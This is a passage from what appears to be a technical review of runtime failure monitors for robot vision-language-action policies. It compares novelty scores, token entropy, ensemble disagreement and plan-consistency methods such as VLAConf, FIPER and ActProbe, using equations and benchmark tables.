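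The choice of sample still matters when the noise is fixed. For π0.5 on a kitchen task, the result over three different samples was 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82.

### Counting familiar states with coin flips

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the demonstrations contained something like the current state. The method keeps the policy frozen and takes the image and instruction vectors from its backbone. It averages each set separately, then combines the two averages with an encoding of the robot's pose and gripper opening to form one vector.

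VLAConf also accounts for how many steps have passed since the rollout began. An open gripper is normal before a grasp, but once the robot should be lifting the object, it suggests that the grasp failed. VLAConf uses the step number to rescale and shift the features, so the same state can count as familiar early in a rollout and unfamiliar later.

The count comes from a coin-flip network. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, invented it to encourage learning agents to explore states that they had rarely visited. In VLAConf, every moment of every demonstration gets a random list of 64 numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network tries to predict this list from the features. It cannot succeed, because the numbers have nothing to do with the features. If the same state occurs n times, with a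 different list each time, the output with the lowest squared error is the average of those lists. For any one of the 64 entries, with coin flips c_1 to c_n, this is

q = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n) / n

Squaring the sum gives n terms of the form c_r², each equal to 1, and cross terms c_r·c_s, each of which averages zero because the flips are independent. The expected square is therefore

E[q²] = (1/n²) · n = 1/n

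For a state seen once, q is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. For a state seen twice, the two flips agree half the time, giving a square of 1, and cancel half the time, giving 0, so the average square is 1/2. The average square is 1/4 for a state seen four times and 0.01 for a state seen 100 times.

A single coin gives a crude estimate, since for a state seen twice the square of the average flip is always 0 or 1. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), which applies the method to language models, notes that using d coins divides the variance by d.

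Under that paper's rule, with VLAConf's 64 coins, the estimate for a state seen twice is 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. VLAConf sums the 64 squares instead of averaging them, which makes every score 64 times larger but doesn't change their order.

The derivation does not cover states that the demonstrations never contained, which are the states a failure monitor most needs to flag. With n = 0 there is no average to learn, and the training loss does not constrain the network's output. If the output happened to be near zero, which is the long-run average of a fair coin, the score would be near zero too, and a state never seen in training would look like one seen thousands of times.

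Even within the demonstrations, the count is only approximate. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses coin-flip networks for language-model reasoning, points out that nearly every state in a high-dimensional continuous space may be unique. A network large enough to memorise the demonstrations would reproduce every random list exactly and give every moment in them the same score. The method works only to the extent that the network gives similar outputs for similar features, so that neighbouring states share an average. Only experiments can show whether this produces high scores in unfamiliar states.

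### How much VLAConf owes to failures

Huang, Gu and colleagues tested VLAConf with π0.5 on three LIBERO suites, using the highest score in the first half of each rollout. The table gives the AUROC for failures and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower Brier scores are better.

| Method | Learns from | Failure AUROC | Brier score |
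|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | Labeled rollouts | 0.500 | 0.094 |
| DeepSVDD | Successful demonstrations | 0.571 | 0.096 |
| Logistic regression | Labeled rollouts | 0.731 | 0.072 |
| VLAConf | Successful demonstrations, then labeled rollouts for calibration | 0.876 | 0.068 |

DeepSVDD, an older one-class method, trains a network to map normal data close to a single point and scores new data by their distance from that point. It also learned from successful demonstrations but did barely better than chance, so a monitor's performance depends heavily on how it models success.

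VLAConf learns its raw score from successes alone, but its last step also uses failures. This step, called Platt scaling, converts the score into a probability by fitting two numbers to rollouts labeled as successes or failures. Huang, Gu and colleagues set aside 50 of the 500 rollouts in each suite for this. Because π0.5 succeeded about 91 percent of the time, only four or five of the 50 would have been failures.

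These labels affect the Brier score but not the AUROC. The conversion never assigns a higher chance of success to a rollout with a higher raw score, so it does not change how VLAConf ranks the rollouts in a suite. The AUROC of 0.876 therefore reflects what the scoring network learned from successes.

VLAConf beat logistic regression, but the regression had to learn from the same 50 rollouts per suite, and a classifier with a long feature vector cannot learn much from four or five failures. Although having so few failures is realistic for a good policy, the comparison did not include a probe trained on several hundred rollouts, as SAFE was.

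Using the halfway point may also have raised the AUROC. For a successful rollout, this point is half the time until the robot first succeeded, which nobody knows while the robot is still working. Failed rollouts have no first success and usually run longer, so their halfway point probably comes later. The maximum score tends to be higher over a longer period, and late step numbers are themselves unfamiliar because demonstrations end when the task is done. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing rollouts of equal length.

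On a real Franka arm, VLAConf's probabilities were not useful. A forecast that always gives a task's overall success rate, p, has a Brier score of p(1 − p), and VLAConf did slightly worse than this on all three tasks:

| Task | Successes | VLAConf | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

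The constant forecast was chosen with knowledge of the outcomes, but a monitor that can watch the robot should still beat it. VLAConf's raw scores might rank the rollouts better than its probabilities suggest, but Huang, Gu and colleagues give no AUROC for the real robot.

### Does unfamiliar mean likely to fail?

RND, logpZO, the Mahalanobis distance and the coin-flip network all measure how unfamiliar a state is. These scores predict failure only if the policy tends to fail in unfamiliar states. Huang, Gu and colleagues assume that, at the same stage of the same task, a state with more support among successful runs is at least as likely to lead to success as one with less. They argue that this follows from imitation learning, because the policy was trained on the states that the demonstrations cover.

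In many experiments, policies do fail more often on average when conditions are unfamiliar. When Xu and colleagues raised the camera partway through, one policy's success rate fell from 77 to 53 percent at hanging up a tool, and from 98 to 84 percent at moving a can. But novelty is a limited warning sign, because on the can task a monitor that predicted failure whenever the camera had been raised would have been wrong 84 percent of the time.

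How much a change lowers the success rate depends on both the change and the policy. In Huang, Gu and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 succeeded in 96 percent of rollouts with altered lighting, 83 percent with altered backgrounds and 16 percent with altered camera positions, though all three changes make the images unfamiliar. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, succeeded in only 35 percent with altered lighting.

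VLAConf's predictions from before the robot moves allow a cleaner test, because rollout length cannot influence them. If unfamiliar scenes were more likely to lead to failure, the score should separate failures from successes among rollouts with the same type of change, but it hardly did. For π0.5 with altered layouts, VLAConf's Brier score was 0.163, while always forecasting the success rate would have given 0.161. Averaged over all seven types of change in LIBERO-Plus, the figures were 0.145 and 0.143. By the halfway point, VLAConf's error had dropped to 0.041. The useful signal, if it is not just rollout length, therefore comes from what happens once the robot is moving, not from how strange the scene looks at the start.

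Xu and colleagues ran into the same problem on their real robot. When they set alarm thresholds using rollouts under normal conditions, most of the scores did worse under altered conditions, and some flagged nearly every rollout, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, and suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds based on successful rollouts in the altered conditions worked better. But a one-class score is much less convenient if it needs new rollouts for every change in conditions.

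This problem is more serious for a generalist policy, as Gu and colleagues object, because a new task can look unfamiliar from the first step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) likewise argues that monitors which treat successful runs as the norm struggle with unseen conditions. In Gu and colleagues' SimplerEnv tests, the performance of the Mahalanobis distance fell almost to chance on unseen tasks, even though the method could also compare each state with past failures.

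Failures can also occur in states that look familiar. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss failures in which the policy confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither the policy's features nor its actions look unusual.

### Separating novelty from failure

VLAConf addresses this by using the step number to compare each state with the right stage of the task. This seems to help on tasks that the demonstrations cover. Without the step number, VLAConf's Brier score for π0.5 at the halfway point was 0.088, no better than the roughly 0.086 that a constant forecast would have scored on those rollouts. With the step number, it was 0.067, against about 0.079 for a constant forecast.

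However, a new task is still unfamiliar to a monitor that is given the step number. Huang, Gu and colleagues tested altered tasks from LIBERO-Pro, but π0.5 succeeded in fewer than 4 percent of those rollouts, which is too few to show whether a monitor would wrongly flag successes on unfamiliar tasks.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, start from the view that novelty alone is not failure. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy is also unsure what to do. It measures the first with RND on the policy's encoded observations, and the second with action-chunk entropy, which is high when repeated samples of the next action chunk are widely scattered. It adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so that one odd moment does not trigger an alarm. With η_O and η_A for the two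 sums and γ_O and γ_A for their thresholds, the rule is

alarm at step t if η_O(t) > γ_O(t) and η_A(t) > γ_A(t)

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They ran each task under both normal and altered conditions. On average, both scores were higher for failures under normal conditions than for successes under altered ones. A failure monitor should rank them this way, whereas a detector of altered conditions would give the successes higher scores.

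Requiring both signals greatly reduced false alarms. The table shows the results for two ways of setting the thresholds, one more sensitive than the other.

| Rule | Thresholds | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Sensitive | 92% | 35% |
| Either signal | Sensitive | 100% | 95% |
| Both signals | Cautious | 72% | 16% |
| Either signal | Cautious | 98% | 82% |

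With the sensitive thresholds, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 74 percent for action-chunk entropy alone, 67 percent for RND alone and 69 percent for logpZO. Most of FIPER's performance therefore came from action-chunk entropy. Adding the novelty condition changed accuracy by at most one percentage point on the three simulated tasks. It helped most with pushing the chair, where accuracy rose from 80 to 96 percent. All of these figures may be somewhat too high, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on the same five tasks.

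Under this rule, however, FIPER raises no alarm when a policy confidently does the wrong thing in a strange scene, because the policy's action entropy stays low. VLA-FAIL, by Seligmann and colleagues, instead raises an alarm if either the Mahalanobis distance or the disagreement between consecutive action chunks is too high. These results don't show which rule suits a generalist policy on new tasks, because FIPER's policies each performed a single task and VLA-FAIL needs the data on which the policy was fine-tuned.

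Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, leave the decision to a vision-language model. Their monitor, FIDeL, passes the camera images through a separate, pretrained image encoder instead of using the policy's activations. For each moment of the demonstrations, it stores the mean and spread of the features in each part of the image. It then compares the current image with every stored moment and uses the closest match, so it does not treat a robot as abnormal just for being slow, as a monitor that relies on the step number might.

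If the image still looks abnormal, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters receives the current image, the matching image from a demonstration, a heatmap of the unusual regions and a description of the task. It assesses whether the difference threatens the task. For example, the robot should stop for a spilled cup but not for somebody walking past in the background.

To test this, Rolland and colleagues built BotFails, a dataset of ten household and industrial tasks that people performed by remote control. They also recorded a learned policy doing a soldering task. On that task, the share of acceptable frames that the anomaly detector did not flag dropped by 23 percent once harmless anomalies counted as acceptable. With the filter, the full system flagged 85.8 percent of failure frames and did not flag 74.8 percent of other frames.

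The filter is slow to run, and it sometimes classifies a real failure as harmless. Adding it also means that the monitor no longer relies on successes alone. The anomaly detector still learns only from successes, but the vision-language model uses general knowledge from other data to judge what counts as a spill or a dropped tool.

*VLA-Scope* instead uses novelty as one input to a predictor trained on both successes and failures. It uses the first image and the instruction to predict which type of unfamiliar condition the robot faces, and includes that category in its logistic regression. Such a predictor can learn from past outcomes that altered lighting rarely matters to a given policy but a moved camera usually does.

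## The case for watching only the robot's outputs

An unfamiliar scene does no harm as long as the policy still moves the robot correctly. A problem inside the policy can cause a failure only through the commands that reach the motors, so some researchers monitor only these outputs. If the commands become hesitant, jerky or inconsistent before a failure, a monitor can detect this without reading any activations.

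A monitor that watches only outputs is also not tied to one network. *Tri-Info* (2026) covers six policies and includes an experiment that moves failure detectors from π0.5 in simulation to a different policy, ACT, on a real robot. The main comparison excluded detectors that read activations, because the two policies' activation vectors have different lengths.

### Token probabilities and entropy

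For a policy that outputs action tokens, the simplest signal is how probable the chosen tokens were. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, take the average:

c_t = (1/D) Σ_d max_k p_{t,d}(k)

Here D is the number of tokens in an action (seven for OpenVLA), and p_{t,d}(k) is the probability of bin k for token d at step t. The *SAFE* baselines use −log p of the chosen tokens instead. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

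H_{t,d} = −Σ_k p_{t,d}(k) log p_{t,d}(k)

With OpenVLA's 256 bins, the entropy is 0 when the policy puts all its probability on one bin and log 256 ≈ 5.5 when all bins are equally likely.

Both quantities measure the policy's confidence in its next movement, not the likelihood that the task will succeed. Zollo and Zemel found that OpenVLA's confidence differed most between successful and failed rollouts about halfway through, and that the gap closed near the end. They point out that a policy can still give its next action a high probability after an irreversible failure. For example, after the arm has dropped a pot, the policy may still assign a high probability to the motion for placing it.

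A monitor's accuracy also depends on how it combines the entropies over time. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, ran OpenVLA on four LIBERO suites and first averaged the entropy over each whole rollout. On LIBERO-10 this did no better than chance, as in the *SAFE* experiments. Successful rollouts contained harmless stretches of high entropy during small adjustments, while many failures had low entropy except for a short spike near the decisive mistake. Tang and colleagues therefore scored each rollout by its highest average entropy over any window of 70 steps, about 3.5 seconds. They then gave more weight to moments when a command reversed direction, and tuned the weights on labeled rollouts. The table gives the AUROC on rollouts not used for tuning.

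| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the rollout | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Highest window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Highest window, reversals weighted | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| Highest window, all weights tuned | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from the window. Some of it may be due to rollout length, because failed rollouts run longer and so contain more windows. But length cannot explain all of it, because the single highest entropy in a rollout also benefits from longer rollouts and did worse than the average.

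The evidence that reversals signal failure is weaker. When Tang and colleagues used an optimiser to set the weights, the weights favoured reversals on two suites and steady movement on the other two.

### Rewording the instruction

A policy's confidence can also depend on how somebody happens to phrase the task. To reduce this effect, Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 rewordings of each instruction, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup". They ran the policy on each rewording and averaged the confidences:

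c_ens = (1/r) Σ_i c⁽ⁱ⁾

where r is the number of rewordings. The robot still acts on the original instruction, and the monitor discards the actions that the rewordings produce.

The main measure was calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate. The rewordings cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40 percent when only the confidence before the first movement was used. The Brier score, which also rewards distinguishing successful rollouts from failed ones, improved less. A monitor that always output the average success rate would have no calibration error but could not identify failures, so these results are only modest evidence that rewording helps predict them.

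Another option is to measure how much the actions differ between rewordings of an instruction. The usual amount of disagreement varies widely between policies. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), it was 0.024 for a strong policy and 0.281 for a weak one on the same tasks, although the figures are only roughly comparable. Each policy would therefore need its own alarm threshold. The weak policy's confidence also did little to identify the wording it was trained on. Given the training instruction and three rewordings, it was most confident about the training instruction only 37 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

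### Learning when to ask for help

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, argue that a single score per action chunk discards too much. Their monitor keeps four numbers for every token that π0-FAST outputs. Two are the entropy and −log p of the chosen token. The other two come from the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and are meant to separate ambiguity in the data from gaps in the policy's knowledge. The estimate for gaps in knowledge is

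EU = K / Σ_k (α_k + 1)

where α_1 to α_K are the K highest logits. If two tokens have logits of 20 each, each has a probability of one half and EU is 2/42, or about 0.05. If both logits are 1, the probabilities are the same but EU is 2/4 = 0.5. The first case is supposed to represent a policy that knows two good options, and the second a policy that knows neither. However, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and therefore the training loss too, so ordinary training does not give the overall level of the logits this meaning.

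A small transformer reads the four numbers for each token in a chunk and outputs the probability that the robot needs help. Karli and colleagues trained one version on labels for every step, marking a step as needing help if the action did not contribute to progress. A second version learned only from the outcome of each rollout. It combines the step scores ℓ_t into a score for the rollout with a soft maximum,

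ℓ = (1/λ) log Σ_t exp(λ ℓ_t), with λ = 6

so one alarming step is enough to predict failure. Unlike the SAFE losses, this does not require every step of a failed rollout to look like a failure.

Both versions were tested on a real arm in a toy kitchen, on tasks such as lifting a carrot and putting a pot in the sink. Under familiar conditions, the version trained on step labels identified the steps needing help with an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.45 for a threshold on entropy and 0.29 for the version trained on outcomes. When the objects were new or in new places, its F1 score fell to 0.53, slightly below the entropy threshold's 0.56, but its accuracy was still higher, at 69 percent compared with 50 percent. As with SAFE, some of the advantage under familiar conditions may come from training on labels.

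The monitor worked fairly well on another version of the same policy. A monitor trained on all the kitchen data predicted outcomes with 82 percent accuracy for a π0-FAST fine-tuned on LIBERO, compared with 94 percent for one trained on the LIBERO rollouts.

Training on step labels also made the monitor request help much more often. In the timing test, its first request came at about step 5.6 of a failed rollout, and it made 0.71 requests per successful rollout. The version trained on outcomes made its first request later, at step 7.9, but made only 0.12 requests per successful rollout.

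### Spread among repeated samples

For flow-matching policies, the simplest signal is the variance among repeatedly sampled chunks,

V = (1/K) Σ_k ‖A^k − Ā‖²

where A^1 to A^K are the sampled chunks and Ā is their mean.

Variance is misleading when a task has more than one good solution. Suppose a robot can grasp a mug on either side, and we divide its possible sideways movements into ten one-centimetre bins. A competent policy might put half its samples in the leftmost bin and half in the rightmost, for a variance of 20.25 cm², while an uncertain policy that spreads its samples evenly over all ten bins would have a variance of only 8.25 cm².

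Römer and colleagues designed action-chunk entropy, one of the two signals in FIPER, to deal with this. In the mug example, the entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the competent policy and log 10 ≈ 2.30 for the confused one, which is the right order. For a chunk of H actions and B samples, the score is

ACE = Σ_{i=0}^{H−1} Ê(a_i⁽¹⁾, …, a_i⁽ᴮ⁾)

where Ê sorts the samples of the i-th action into bins, one dimension at a time, and estimates their entropy. Treating each action separately keeps the number of samples manageable, since estimating the entropy of whole chunks would take far more.

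A choice between two good grasps still scores higher than a single grasp, which has an entropy of zero, and summing over the chunk widens the gap. If the two approaches stay apart for 16 actions, the total entropy is 16 × 0.69 ≈ 11.1. A policy that is certain of its first 12 actions and spreads the last four evenly over ten bins scores only 4 × 2.30 = 9.2, although it is more likely to fail.

*LM-X* (2026) makes the same point about flow-matching policies, whose samples may vary because several actions are valid or because control is unpredictable. The LM-X policy learns to predict the size of its own error in each denoising direction, but this estimate does not separate missing knowledge from other causes of error either.

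Spread can also be low when a policy fails. A policy that has misread its instruction can produce 32 nearly identical action chunks that all reach for the wrong object. Every measure of spread is then close to zero, and taking more samples does not help.

### Separately trained policies

Comparing several policies can help with both problems. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles, in which several neural networks learn the same task from different random starting points. Training makes their outputs agree on familiar inputs but lets them differ on others, so disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Seligmann and colleagues note that researchers in imitation learning have used the variance across an ensemble to decide when a robot should hand over to a human expert.

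Few researchers have tried this with VLAs, which are expensive to train. In the VLA literature, "disagreement" mostly means differences between repeated samples from one policy, or between its responses to reworded prompts or altered images.

One of the exceptions is the work of Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. They start with one pretrained policy and fine-tune two copies on the same data in different random orders. Their score, velocity-field disagreement, compares the directions in which the two copies would change the same partly denoised actions:

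VFD = average over noise samples and denoising steps of [s/(1−s)] · ‖v₁(x_s, o) − v₂(x_s, o)‖²

Here o is the observation, and x_s is the action chunk at stage s, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions). The weight s/(1−s) is 1 at s = 0.5 and 9 at s = 0.9, so later differences count more. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues prove that with this weighting, and in the limit of infinitely small steps, the score equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two copies' action distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In practice, they average the score over both directions of comparison.

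If both copies have learned to grasp the mug on either side, their denoising directions agree and the score is low, even when the sampled actions vary widely. Comparing finished actions can show disagreement in the same case, because one copy might go left and the other right. However, comparing directions requires access to the denoising process, so the monitor can no longer work from the commands alone.

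They set alarm thresholds from successful rollouts and tested the method on a simulated pushing task, LIBERO-Plus and three real tasks with unfamiliar objects in the background. Its balanced accuracy averaged 72 percent, compared with 61 percent for action-chunk entropy and 64 percent for logpZO, the best of the other methods. The ensemble was also better than the novelty scores at ignoring harmless changes, raising no alarm in 81 percent of successful rollouts, compared with 58 percent for logpZO and 54 percent for RND.

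On the real tasks, accuracy was 73 percent with two copies and 78 percent with four. Adding random noise to the weights of a single policy, which avoids training a second one, gave 68 percent. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also perturbs a single policy.

Two copies of one pretrained policy may share its mistakes and so agree when both are wrong. An independent test suggests that their disagreement mostly reflects which tasks the training data covered. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, trained pairs of SmolVLA policies and compared their disagreement on the opening images with how often the policy succeeded. Tasks with more disagreement had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Counting the demonstrations of each task predicted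 success at least as well, with a correlation of 0.82.

Within a task, the disagreement hardly distinguished failures from successes (AUROC 0.55). This is compatible with the results of Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, who measured disagreement while the robot was moving. In the tests by Keller and colleagues, 44 percent of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position, and the opening image could not have predicted that variation.

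### Consistency between successive plans

Another signal comes from the overlap between successive action chunks. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced STAC, short for statistical temporal action consistency, on the hypothesis that large changes between overlapping plans precede failure. At each planning step, the monitor draws a batch of plans, cuts them to the part that overlaps with the previous batch, and measures the distance between the two batches. One suitable distance is the maximum mean discrepancy,

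MMD² = mean κ(a, a′) + mean κ(b, b′) − 2 · mean κ(a, b)

where a and a′ are plans from the old batch, b and b′ are plans from the new one, and κ is a similarity that is 1 for identical plans and near 0 for very different ones.

Because STAC compares batches of plans, it can tolerate a policy with two good options. If half the plans go left and half go right in both batches, the three averages are all 0.5 and the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But once the robot starts moving left, all the new plans will go left, and the distance becomes 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. Römer and colleagues observed that STAC tends to give high uncertainty scores when a policy settles on one of several options, even though this is a normal part of succeeding.

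A policy can also carry out a bad plan consistently, so the full monitor in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* adds a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress.

VLA-FAIL uses a cheaper version called action chunk consistency, which needs only the plans that the policy produces anyway. For each direction d in which the gripper can move, Seligmann and colleagues compute the average difference between the old and new positions and divide by v_d, the distance that the new plan covers in that direction:

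ACC = (1/D) Σ_d (1/v_d) · mean_i |a_old,i,d − a_new,i,d|

A one-centimetre mismatch therefore counts as 0.5 in a two-centimetre movement, but only 0.05 in a 20-centimetre movement. A lower limit on v_d keeps the score from becoming very large when the robot is nearly still.

Since robots also change their plans in successful rollouts, the monitor smooths the score heavily. Each update keeps 90 percent of the old value and adds 10 percent of the new one, so an isolated change of plan barely raises the score. If the disagreement lasts, the score takes seven updates to reach half its full value, which would be about three and a half seconds at two plans a second.

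### ActProbe's two signals

Huang and colleagues take the case for outputs furthest. Their monitor, ActProbe, needs one action chunk at a time and computes two numbers from it. The first is the temporal consistency error, the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of successive chunks:

TCE_t = 1/((H − s)·D) · Σ_i ‖a_old,i − a_new,i‖²

H is the length of a chunk, s is the number of actions the robot executes before planning again, and D is the number of dimensions in an action. Suppose D = 1 and the chunks overlap by three actions. The old plan for those three actions was (0.10, 0.12, 0.14) and the new one is (0.10, 0.20, 0.30). The differences are 0, 0.08 and 0.16. Their squares add up to 0.032, and dividing by 3 gives an error of about 0.0107. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so its predictions do not overlap. For that policy, the error compares each action with the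 one before and measures jerkiness, not a change of plan.

The second number is the action chunk magnitude, the square root of the sum of all squared values in the chunk. If the two plans above were complete chunks, their magnitudes would be 0.21 and 0.37. Huang and colleagues argue that normal progress consists of small, smooth movements and that oversized corrections often come before a failure.

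ActProbe passes both numbers to an LSTM, together with the elapsed time as a fraction of the time limit. A small second network combines the LSTM's memory with the current inputs and outputs a failure probability, so the monitor can respond to both gradual drift and sudden jumps. A separate language model encodes the task description, and this encoding sets the LSTM's starting state. The probe has about 24,000 trainable parameters, not counting the language model. It learns from both successful and failed rollouts, with every step labeled by the final outcome. It therefore still requires collecting failures, even though it doesn't use activations.

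### Early warnings on new tasks

Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with other monitors in five simulated settings. They trained each method on the same rollouts, up to 50 per task, and calculated the AUROC from the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout. The table gives the results in percent for seen tasks, then unseen tasks. The last setting, which consisted of multi-stage household tasks, had no unseen tasks.

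| Setting | Nearest neighbours, cosine | LogpZO, on actions | STAC-Single | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 68.9 / 57.2 | 73.1 / 58.3 | 65.3 / 65.2 | 78.2 / 59.2 | 77.3 / 58.9 | 80.1 / 71.4 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.1 / 42.0 | 57.7 / 52.6 | – | 75.7 / 55.9 | 80.9 / 67.9 | 76.3 / 73.8 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 65.5 / 70.3 | 68.6 / 65.5 | 73.6 / 73.8 | 70.9 / 61.3 | 74.2 / 61.5 | 77.4 / 76.3 |
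| π0.5, RoboCasa | 56.3 / 44.4 | 70.7 / 67.2 | 62.3 / 66.0 | 74.9 / 73.1 | 73.7 / 71.0 | 70.0 / 73.8 |
| π0.5, multi-stage | 71.1 | 73.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 74.7 | 82.7 |

ActProbe had the highest AUROC on unseen tasks in all four settings that included them. It beat SAFE-MLP by 12.5 points for π0, 5.9 for OpenVLA, and 9 on average. STAC-Single, which involves no training, averaged 68.3 over the three policies it applies to, compared with 63.8 for SAFE-MLP.

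Huang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which they expect of probes on activations because such probes can learn to recognise the training scenes in which the policy failed. The results fit this explanation. On average, SAFE-MLP lost almost 12 points between seen and unseen tasks, while ActProbe lost about 2.

An experiment with an earlier set of features supports the same conclusion. Adding the gripper's position and velocity to the probe's inputs lowered its AUROC for OpenVLA by 3 points on seen tasks and by more than 10 on unseen ones. Neither result shows that scene appearance in particular is the cause, since activations also encode the task and the arm's position.

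ActProbe's success depends on the task description as well as the actions. On one group of RoboCasa tasks, preparing coffee, it scored 82.3 with the correct description, 62.8 with none and 40.0 with one from an unrelated category. SAFE-MLP scored 77.4 on the same tasks. Without the description, ActProbe also fell behind SAFE-MLP on picking and placing objects, though it stayed ahead on turning appliances on and off and on closing things. The claim that action chunks are sufficient therefore does not hold, but the argument about access still does, because a monitor can get the description without reading the policy's internal activations.

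Elapsed time may also help, because the first quarter of a failed rollout usually lasts longer than the first quarter of a successful one. The same is true of the first half in the VLAConf test. SAFE-MLP's running sum can also benefit from this difference.

Comparing successive plans seems to work at least as well as drawing extra samples. For π0.5 on unseen RoboCasa tasks, a small network that used the overlap between chunks scored 70.5, compared with 68.2 for one that used the spread of repeated samples. The complete ActProbe scored 72.1, slightly higher than FIPER, a good sampling method, which scored 71.0.

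The two signals also transferred between policies to some extent. When Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on GR00T and applied it to π0.5 without changes, its AUROC was 58 to 70 percent, depending on the type of task.

ActProbe also sped up reinforcement learning by ending simulated attempts that looked likely to fail. GR00T reached the same success rate on one task with 2.9 times fewer interactions. This is a much easier use than supervising a real robot, because the probe was retrained continually as the policy improved and a false alarm wasted only one simulated attempt.

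ActProbe performed poorly on a real humanoid robot. With no real data for training or for setting the threshold, it correctly classified 6 of 12 attempts to pick up a pear and 5 of 12 with a milk carton. A coin toss would average 6 of 12 on each. SAFE-MLP got 2 and 3 right, and STAC-Single 0 and 1. STAC-Single was therefore wrong in 23 of 24 attempts, far worse than guessing, which suggests that the thresholds from simulation were badly off for the real robot. If so, the test is weak evidence of how well any of the three signals would rank real failures.

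## Do internal signals beat output entropy and disagreement?

Monitors that read activations have beaten token entropy in direct tests, although most of those tests used only its simplest versions. Results conflict for comparisons with disagreement between sampled actions or consistency between successive plans. On several real tasks, comparing each plan with the previous one predicts failure better than a distance computed from activations. Two broad comparisons that include trained probes also gave conflicting results. ActProbe, which doesn't use activations, ranked first on new tasks in one and last on average in the other.

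### Token probability and reworded prompts

Gu and colleagues found that token uncertainty was close to chance at predicting OpenVLA's failures. Huang, Gu and colleagues later compared VLAConf with two output-based methods on OpenVLA-OFT. One uses the probabilities of the policy's action tokens, and the other is Zollo and Zemel's average over reworded instructions. The table gives Brier scores averaged over three LIBERO suites, where lower is better. The last column gives the score for a forecast that always predicts each suite's success rate. That score varies slightly because the methods did not all use the same rollouts.

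| Method | Before the robot moves | Halfway | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.222 | 0.176 | 0.167 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| VLAConf without the step number | 0.169 | 0.166 | 0.170 |
| VLAConf | 0.161 | 0.107 | 0.163 |

Token probability did worse than the constant forecast, and the reworded prompts did barely better. The prompts had a lower calibration error than VLAConf (0.028 compared with 0.119), but Huang, Gu and colleagues attribute this to probabilities that stay close to the average success rate.

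VLAConf was clearly the best at the halfway point, but activations alone do not explain its lead. Without the step number, it did no better than the reworded prompts. If the halfway point depended on when the robot finished, as it did for π0.5, successes and failures reached it at different step numbers, and only VLAConf could use that difference. Its lead also varied greatly between suites. Its Brier score was almost perfect on LIBERO-Goal, at 0.007, but on LIBERO-Object it was 0.195, compared with 0.211 for a constant forecast.

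The gap was even wider on LIBERO-Plus, where VLAConf scored 0.033 at the halfway point and the reworded prompts scored 0.175. Before the robot moved, both had scored 0.173. The same doubt about step numbers applies here.

Neither this comparison nor the one in *SAFE* included Tang and colleagues' windowed entropy, which did much better than averaging entropy over the whole rollout. Activations have therefore beaten a fairly crude form of token entropy, and their margin over a better form could be much smaller.

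### Internal distance and plan consistency on real tasks

Flow-matching policies have no token probabilities, so the output-based alternatives to internal signals are disagreement and consistency. Seligmann and colleagues compared both with their last-layer Mahalanobis distance on six real tasks. They tested two policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, with about 80 rollouts of each policy on each task. Blocks and Stack T require precision, while Kitchen and Drawer are long. In Cups, the demonstrations show more than one way to do the task, and in Mixer the robot must follow the instruction closely.

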